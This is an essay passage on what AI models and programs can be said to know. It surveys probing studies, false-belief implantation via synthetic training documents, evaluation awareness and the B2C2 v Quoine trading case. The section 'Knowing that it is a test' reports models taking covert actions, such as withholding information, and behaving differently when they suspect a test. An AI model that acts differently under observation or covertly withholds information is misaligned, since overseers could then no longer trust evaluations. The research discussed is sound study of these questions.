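The classic case is a model that plays Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves almost without error, and a probe could read from its activations which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe would read a disc as flipped. If the model used this information,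 its moves should then have suited the altered board, and they largely did. Judged by that board, its set of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone.

No legal game could reach some of the altered boards, so the model can't have memorised the right moves for them. Davies required something similar of a speaker who tacitly knows a rule, namely a single state that helps cause many different responses. An observer also learns more from altering the boards than from the probe alone, because a probe can find information that a model never uses. An engineer could likewise find a map of the track on the disk of a kart that steers by bumping into walls.

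Later work with general language models has produced less clear results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models move around simple grid worlds laid out in text. They estimated a model's beliefs about its situation from its reports and with probes, and inferred its values from its behaviour. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Changing a model's activations during its reasoning gave only limited control over its next action. Transplanting written reasoning from a different decision gave more control, and the model tended to act as that reasoning suggested.

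These models may have had the facts and failed to use them, or the researchers may have changed the wrong numbers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which reports a similar gap in strategic games, discusses the second possibility. The information that governs an action may be spread widely through the model, and the probe may have found only part of it. The paper argues in response that an accurate estimate was still available to the model when it chose, and that the same gap appeared when the model had already written its estimate down.

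The second half of the reply is better because an estimate in the model's own text is part of the input for its next step, while an estimate that a probe can read may not be readable by the rest of the model. But the model may not take in an estimate just because it is available, as people can walk past the courier's notice at the depot without reading it. Calling the gap a failure to act on a belief assumes that the model has taken the estimate in, and Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

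### An answer the model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contain facts that they don't express. They measured knowledge of each question as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher. They compared external scores with an internal score from a probe. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives its outputs, such as its probability of producing an answer, or of calling the answer true when asked.

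The researchers used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. About 1,700 questions covered people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and who wrote particular books. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, with some randomness, and the researchers added the right answer if it hadn't come up. The probe did better than every external score for every model and every type of question. Its lead over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

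One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
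| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of producing an answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, its probability of calling an answer true does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. By the researchers' definition, the model therefore has perfect internal knowledge of who made the bus, although it answers "BMW" about three times in four.

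The definition of perfect knowledge requires only that right answers come first, so a model can know a fact perfectly while its internal score for the fact is low. Here the probe gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right, and even "Volvo Buses" gets less than half. The question also contains the word "Volvo", so a probe that favoured answers resembling the question would have done well without any information about buses. Favouring such answers wouldn't help with most questions about who married whom.

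In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. Bad luck in sampling alone doesn't explain this, because a model with even a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each try would miss it 1,000 times in a row on only about one question in 23,000.

The result fits Elga and Rayo's idea that information can be available under one elicitation condition and not another. Gemma is like someone who can't think of a word ending in "mt" but accepts "dreamt" at once. The comparison is closest where the model judges answers better than it produces them, because the model itself does both. Asking whether an answer was true worked better than the other external scores in every case.

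When only the probe succeeds, it is less clear whether the model itself knows the answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it can't have learned from them who made this bus, and the information must come from the model. But the probe has learned which of the model's numbers to look at, and the model may have no way to pick them out itself. The probe may also have partly learned to recognise well-formed names, because the wrong answers in its training came from more random sampling than the right ones. This can't easily explain its success with answers that the model almost never gave, although those came from a database and were presumably well formed too.

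The hidden information has some practical use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when they also added the right answer wherever it was missing, so the probe could often identify a right answer that the model had never generated. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether the models also had the related facts, such as that the B58 is a bus, or whether larger models have the same gap.

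### False facts that someone put there

Researchers can also give a model a belief and then look for signs of it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events too recent for the model's original training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others were conceivable claims or plausible-sounding technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The most outrageous included a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

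They compared three methods. One was to put the fact in the model's instructions, in the most convincing wording they could find. Another, called AlphaEdit, changes selected numbers inside the model. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that took the false fact for granted, such as news articles and textbooks, and trained the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested how deep the belief went:

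- Does the model use it in other tasks? A model that believes that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F should write code for a smart oven accordingly, and estimate a bakery's repair bills accordingly too.
- Does it survive pressure? The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that relied on the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
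- Does the fact look true from inside? They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted one.

AlphaEdit mostly failed. Instructions worked well in the oven task and in the estimates, but the model often gave up the belief under pressure. Training on documents worked well in all three respects, except with the most outrageous facts. In a separate test with a model that reasons before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra reasoning made hardly any difference. That model recalled that people usually recommend 350°F for cakes but still chose 450°F.

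The model that got the false fact from its instructions shows what is wrong with defining belief by action in a single setting. It acted as though it had observed that cakes bake at 450°F, and would presumably have acted differently if its instructions had given the usual figure, so it nearly meets Sahbane and colleagues' definition. But it often gave up the claim after a few objections, which suggests that it had only been following its instructions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to combine the two methods by training a model on documents that each came with the relevant fact in its instructions. This worked better than instructions alone, but the resulting belief still held up less well under repeated challenge than one from ordinary training on documents.

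Some of the implanted beliefs were as divided as those of Elga and Rayo's witnesses. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but marked it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for internal differences between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They gave a smaller model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained new probes to tell truth from falsehood on all subjects except the one they were testing. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all of those about recent events and three of the five about earlier, conceivable events. Even when a probe catches a false fact, the model may not disbelieve it. The researchers' documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

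The model can't know these facts, because they are false. But suppose a researcher implants a fact in this way and it turns out to be true. The model would use it, defend it and represent it like other truths, so it would pass all of these tests. It would also have passed them if the fact had been false, because the researcher would have written the same documents. Its belief is like the courier's at the jammed sign. The tests measure how firmly a model holds a belief, while tracking theories concern where the belief came from. For an ordinary fact from the model's original training, we would need to ask whether the people who wrote about it would have written something else if it had been false. They often would have, which is the best reason to think that a model's beliefs can amount to knowledge.

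### Good orbits and a bad law

A model can be right about nearly everything in its training data and still lack the principle behind it. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' movements from the shapes of their orbits before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravitation that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

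They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a model on the positions of the planets. It used the same design as a language model, with 109 million parameters. On systems that it had never met, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further, on a new task: given an orbit, predict the force on the planet. By Newton's law, that force is

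F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, and r is the distance between them. A model that already works with masses and distances should need very few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and searched for the equation that best described its output. The search found five different equations for five samples of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When they gave another program the true masses, speeds and distances to work from, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

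The model had no single state that represented the law and was used for all its predictions, according to the learning test that distinguished Anna from Beth.

The comparison with a program that was told the masses isn't quite fair, because a physicist who saw only the paths couldn't work out the forces either. In Newton's theory, the force on a light planet depends on its own mass, but its path hardly does. In principle, the physicist could find a planet's mass from the slight wobble it causes in its sun, but the researchers rounded positions to about 0.014 of the distance from the Earth to the sun, and Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. Still, the missing masses don't fully explain the model's errors. A system that lacked only the masses should still have made the force weaker at greater distances, and three of the five equations don't contain the distance at all.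 Also, in our own solar system, 1% of the forces is enough to work out each planet's mass.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello models. They gave each possible board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the model on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other games. If the model relies on the board position, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. After learning to play from millions of games, a model of the usual type scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. The same model with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to play raised the first score for four other types of network, but it lowered the second for all five types.

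The models seemed to sort games by which moves were legal next. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which changing a disc inside a model changed its moves. The model contains information about the board that guides its play, but it doesn't readily use that information for anything else. Evans's rat similarly had a state that kept it away from one food but affected nothing else it did.

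The two experiments undermine the inference from accurate predictions to a grasp of Newton's law. Neither is about a general language model, which was trained on thousands of books containing the law and can state it. Richens and colleagues proved that a competent enough agent's choices must reveal how its environment behaves, and the orbit model is consistent with that. An observer could work out from its predictions where each planet will go, but couldn't conclude that the model used Newton's law to make them.

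### Knowing that it is a test

Most of these experiments used invented situations. A model may have information about that too, so "this is a test" is another proposition it might know. An observer could check whether the model says so unprompted, answers correctly when asked if it is being tested, or behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Companies publish a report called a system card with many new models, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model said this in about 13% of the conversations in one automated set of tests. The suspicion was always correct because all the conversations were tests, but a model that suspected a test in every conversation would also have been right every time. To tell whether such remarks depend on whether the model is actually being tested, we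 also need conversations with real users.

For "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study reached 92%.

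This is decent evidence of tracking, since the model's answers vary with the facts. The model may well be responding to cues like tidy formatting or an oddly convenient set of files, and real conversations with those features would mislead it. But people also recognise tests by such signs, just as the courier learned about the bridge from a notice. A more serious limit is that the question itself raised the possibility of a test. A model can answer correctly when asked but never consider the matter unprompted, as with "dreamt".

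The score also doesn't show how often a suspicion would be right in practice. If tests are rare among a model's conversations, most of its suspicions could still be wrong, like most of the alarms from the guard's detector.

The third sign, a change in behaviour, is easy to misread. Tests often contain a temptation or a dilemma that real users rarely present, so a model may behave differently in a test without having any information that it is one. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI addressed this problem in a joint study in September 2025. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information they should have passed on. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers kept the situation the same and altered the reasoning to strengthen or weaken this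 awareness. Covert actions became rarer when the awareness was stronger and more common when it was weaker.

So what a model writes about being tested can affect what it does, as a theory of belief based on action would require. But the researchers supplied part of the text, and Okcu and colleagues found that models also tend to follow reasoning taken from a different decision. The experiment doesn't show that a model has the same information, or acts on it, when its reasoning doesn't mention a test.

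Anthropic's system card reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some tests when the company's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with being tested. This suggests that the model's behaviour can depend on information about being tested, apart from anything it writes. But the researchers may have suppressed something broader, such as a sense that a story is contrived, which would matter in fiction as much as in a test.

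A model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use may still know the difference, like the courier who has read the notice and would have taken the river road anyway.

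## How do courts and ordinary people decide what a machine knew?

Unlike a researcher, a judge settling a dispute between the owners of two programs sometimes has to decide whether a program knew something, because the law may make the outcome depend on what one side knew.

### A trade at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded bitcoin, ether and other digital currencies. It placed most of the standing orders itself, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled.

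B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that based its prices on the best orders on Quoine's exchange. The program's main author, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might be too few orders to work from, so he set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April, orders were so scarce that Quoine's system calculated two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. The firm received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

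Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew this. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved badly, for instance by suspecting a mistake and deliberately keeping quiet.

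In an earlier Singapore case, a man saw printers on a website at a price he realised was too good to be true, and told his friends, who bought some too. The judges could ask what he had been thinking when he placed his order. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the sale of the ether until it was over, so nobody there was thinking anything about it when it happened.

### The programmer's state of mind

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender. To learn the purpose behind what a blender does, we ask the cook who filled it and switched it on. But a trading program may run for months without anyone touching it, so Thorley looked instead to the programmer, who had made it work as it did. He thought this was right for programs that only do what they are programmed to do and "have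 no mind of their own".

Boonen had first set a very high fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. Thorley accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew that orders might run out, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would buy at his fallback price and hadn't considered in any detail how it might happen. Thorley therefore found that Boonen didn't know that a buyer at that price would be making a mistake, though he called this the most troubling aspect of the case.

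B2C2 also won the contract claim on appeal, by four judges to one, in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The majority held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. This defeated Quoine's main argument about mistake, but the majority still considered what B2C2 would have had to know. It asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. It also took into account anything that he or the person running the program learned before the trade. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that Quoine's software had failed, and had left his program running to profit from it, he could have had the relevant knowledge.

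The words "only" and "ever" make this test hard to meet, because the buyer would have to be mistaken in every possible history in which the sale goes through. This resembles Moses's second assumption, that a condition holds in every run in which the agent acts. Boonen said he had set the price for extraordinary market events, and the offer fails the test if even one possible buyer has a good reason to pay that price.

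### An email at 6.15 in the morning

Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He pointed out that B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Boonen could quickly see that nothing extraordinary had happened to the market, because his firm traded on 15 exchanges.

The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen believed after the trades, and that a man who had planned to exploit such an error wouldn't have reacted that way. Mance thought it showed what anyone who understood the trades would have believed. In his view, a court should be able to set the trades aside if a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have seen them as the result of a fundamental error, and if reversing them would not harm an innocent third party.

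The majority rejected a similar proposal from Quoine as "wholly artificial". Both sides had chosen to let programs make their contracts without reserving a right to look at the terms first, and Quoine's own conditions described a completed order as irreversible. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", replied that people who use them don't agree to accept the results of every breakdown.

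Mance's test relies on what Boonen would have known if he had been watching. Boonen didn't actually know this, just as the courier with a phone doesn't yet know what she could look up. Mance accepts this, saying that neither side could have been aware of the mistake when it happened. His test is a sensible rule for when it is fair to keep a windfall, but it doesn't establish what anyone knew at the time.

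Neither approach depends on what B2C2's program knew. According to the judgments, the step that produced the fallback price used only the orders on Quoine's exchange. It would have produced the same price whether Quoine's software had failed or other sellers had deliberately withdrawn, so the program's local state didn't carry the information that there had been an error. By most tests that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed, the program didn't know about the error.

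### A program that chooses its own prices

Thorley left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that could be "said to have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley commented in 2019 that the case might have been much harder if the program had chosen its own price limits.

Suppose B2C2 had trained a program to make as much money as possible. From its past trades, the program has learned to ask 10 bitcoin per ether when another firm's software has broken down, and to ask the market price otherwise. The owner has never examined why it is so profitable. The program's prices depend on other people's errors, but its programmer doesn't know it makes these offers, so he doesn't know that they attract only mistaken buyers. As it stands, the majority's test would probably let B2C2 keep the money, although the case for returning it looks stronger than before.

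The majority limited its test to "deterministic" programs, which it described as always giving the same output for the same input and as unable to develop their own responses to new conditions. A trained program can fit the first description without fitting the second. If it makes no random choices, then after training it will always respond to the same orders with the same price, but nobody decided what that price would be. The majority looked to the programmer because the program carries out his decisions, and that reason doesn't apply to a trained program like this.

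A court could put more weight on what the owner learned while the program was running. If he read a report that most of the program's profits came from other firms' breakdowns, and left it running for that reason, he would have something close to the knowledge the majority required. An owner who never read the report would lack that knowledge, though a judge could still say a reasonable owner would have read it.

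Mance's test applies unchanged to the trained program because it doesn't depend on how the program came to set its price. But it works only for glaring errors. Suppose the program has learned to charge 2% above the market rate whenever the other firm's prices are out of date. A reasonable trader who looked at one of these sales would see nothing odd, even if the program detected out-of-date prices almost perfectly. To discover this ability, we would have to give the program pairs of situations that differ only in whether the other firm's prices are current.

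Legislators can sometimes avoid the question of what a machine knew. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still offer evidence about what was foreseeable, so a court may still have to consider what they could have expected.

### When not looking counts as knowing

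Criminal law often makes guilt depend on whether someone acted "knowingly". The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for US states, defines the term in section 2.02. A person acts knowingly with respect to the circumstances if she is aware that they exist, and with respect to a result if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it.

The Code then relaxes the first requirement. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't exist. The Code gives no figure for "high". Suppose someone offers a courier a large sum to carry a sealed parcel, and she takes care not to ask what is in it. If the parcel contains drugs and she is aware that this is highly probable, then under the Code she knows it contains drugs, even if she has never made up her mind about it.

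This is a weaker standard than most philosophers would accept. A courier at a jammed sign would meet it if she were confident that the bridge was closed and it happened to be closed that day. The standard makes sense if the aim is to decide who deserves punishment, because someone who is nearly sure that she is carrying drugs, and is right, seems no less guilty if her evidence turns out to be a label that fell off another parcel. Wisconsin's criminal code is looser still. According to a comparison by the North Dakota Legislature, it uses "know" to require only that the person believe the fact exists. Read by itself, that definition doesn't require the belief to be true.

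The Code's rule doesn't mention deliberate ignorance. It applies equally to a courier who had no chance to look inside the parcel, but not to one who refused to look and thought drugs unlikely. The second courier may be reckless, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but recklessness is a lesser fault. Courts often address deliberate ignorance more directly by letting prosecutors prove knowledge through "willful blindness". A casebook on H2O, a collection of free legal textbooks, explains that this stops defendants from gaming the knowledge requirement but is controversial because it may weaken the requirement of actual knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal likewise treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

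A refusal to look can suggest near-certainty or only suspicion, depending on the agent's motive. When the courier declined a 12-second check on the bridge, her refusal suggested that she was almost certain, because she wanted to avoid a mistake and the check could have prevented one. The courier with the parcel may refuse because looking would leave her without an excuse, which suggests that she suspects something, though she could be far from certain.

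The Code's definition of a "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations, but doesn't mention programs. If the owner of the trained trading program switches off its records, a court following the Code would ask how probable he thought it was that the program was exploiting breakdowns. If he thought it highly probable, that would count as knowledge of the fact, but he would not meet the Singapore majority's test if he also thought that some of the buyers might not be mistaken.

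### Do people mean it when they say that a robot knew?

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, note that philosophers and computer scientists have often warned that using psychological language about AI can lead to "premature conclusions of ethical or legal significance". Most people don't seem to share this worry. In one study, participants expected a Chinese robot to recognise landmarks in Hong Kong better than landmarks in New York, and expected the reverse of an English one. They apparently inferred what the robot knew from its background, as they would with a tourist.

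Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants judged how wrong the action was, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether it had been reckless or had wanted to cause harm. Their judgements, including those about mental states, were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent.

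This doesn't settle whether they meant "know" literally. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in Paris without believing that phones think. Stuart and Kneer therefore let participants choose a weaker description, that the robot "knew" in quotation marks but didn't really know. Participants were generally unwilling to choose it.

They may still not have meant that the robot was conscious. People also say, usually literally, that a company knew its product was dangerous, but few think the company has experiences. In another study, by Jaime Banks, participants attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike, but roughly 60% said no when asked directly whether a robot had a mind. These answers are consistent if people think an agent can know something just by having the information and being able to act on it. The answers may change as people get used to machines that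 talk. In a survey of 300 US residents that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, only a third were sure that ChatGPT has no experiences at all.

Stuart and Kneer found, unexpectedly, that people blamed the robot less when its action caused harm than when it didn't. They suggest that participants were implicitly aware of the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. If so, ordinary people resemble the Singapore judges, who also turned to the people behind the machines when there was a loss to account for. But participants might also have blamed the robot less because punishing it would do nothing for the victims.

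The story described the agent as knowingly running a risk, so participants didn't have to work out from its behaviour whether it knew. A harder test would show people only the trades between B2C2 and Quoine's customers and ask whether B2C2's program knew that something had gone wrong. Anyone who said yes because of the extraordinary price would be mistaken, since the program would have asked the same price if the other sellers had chosen to withdraw their orders.
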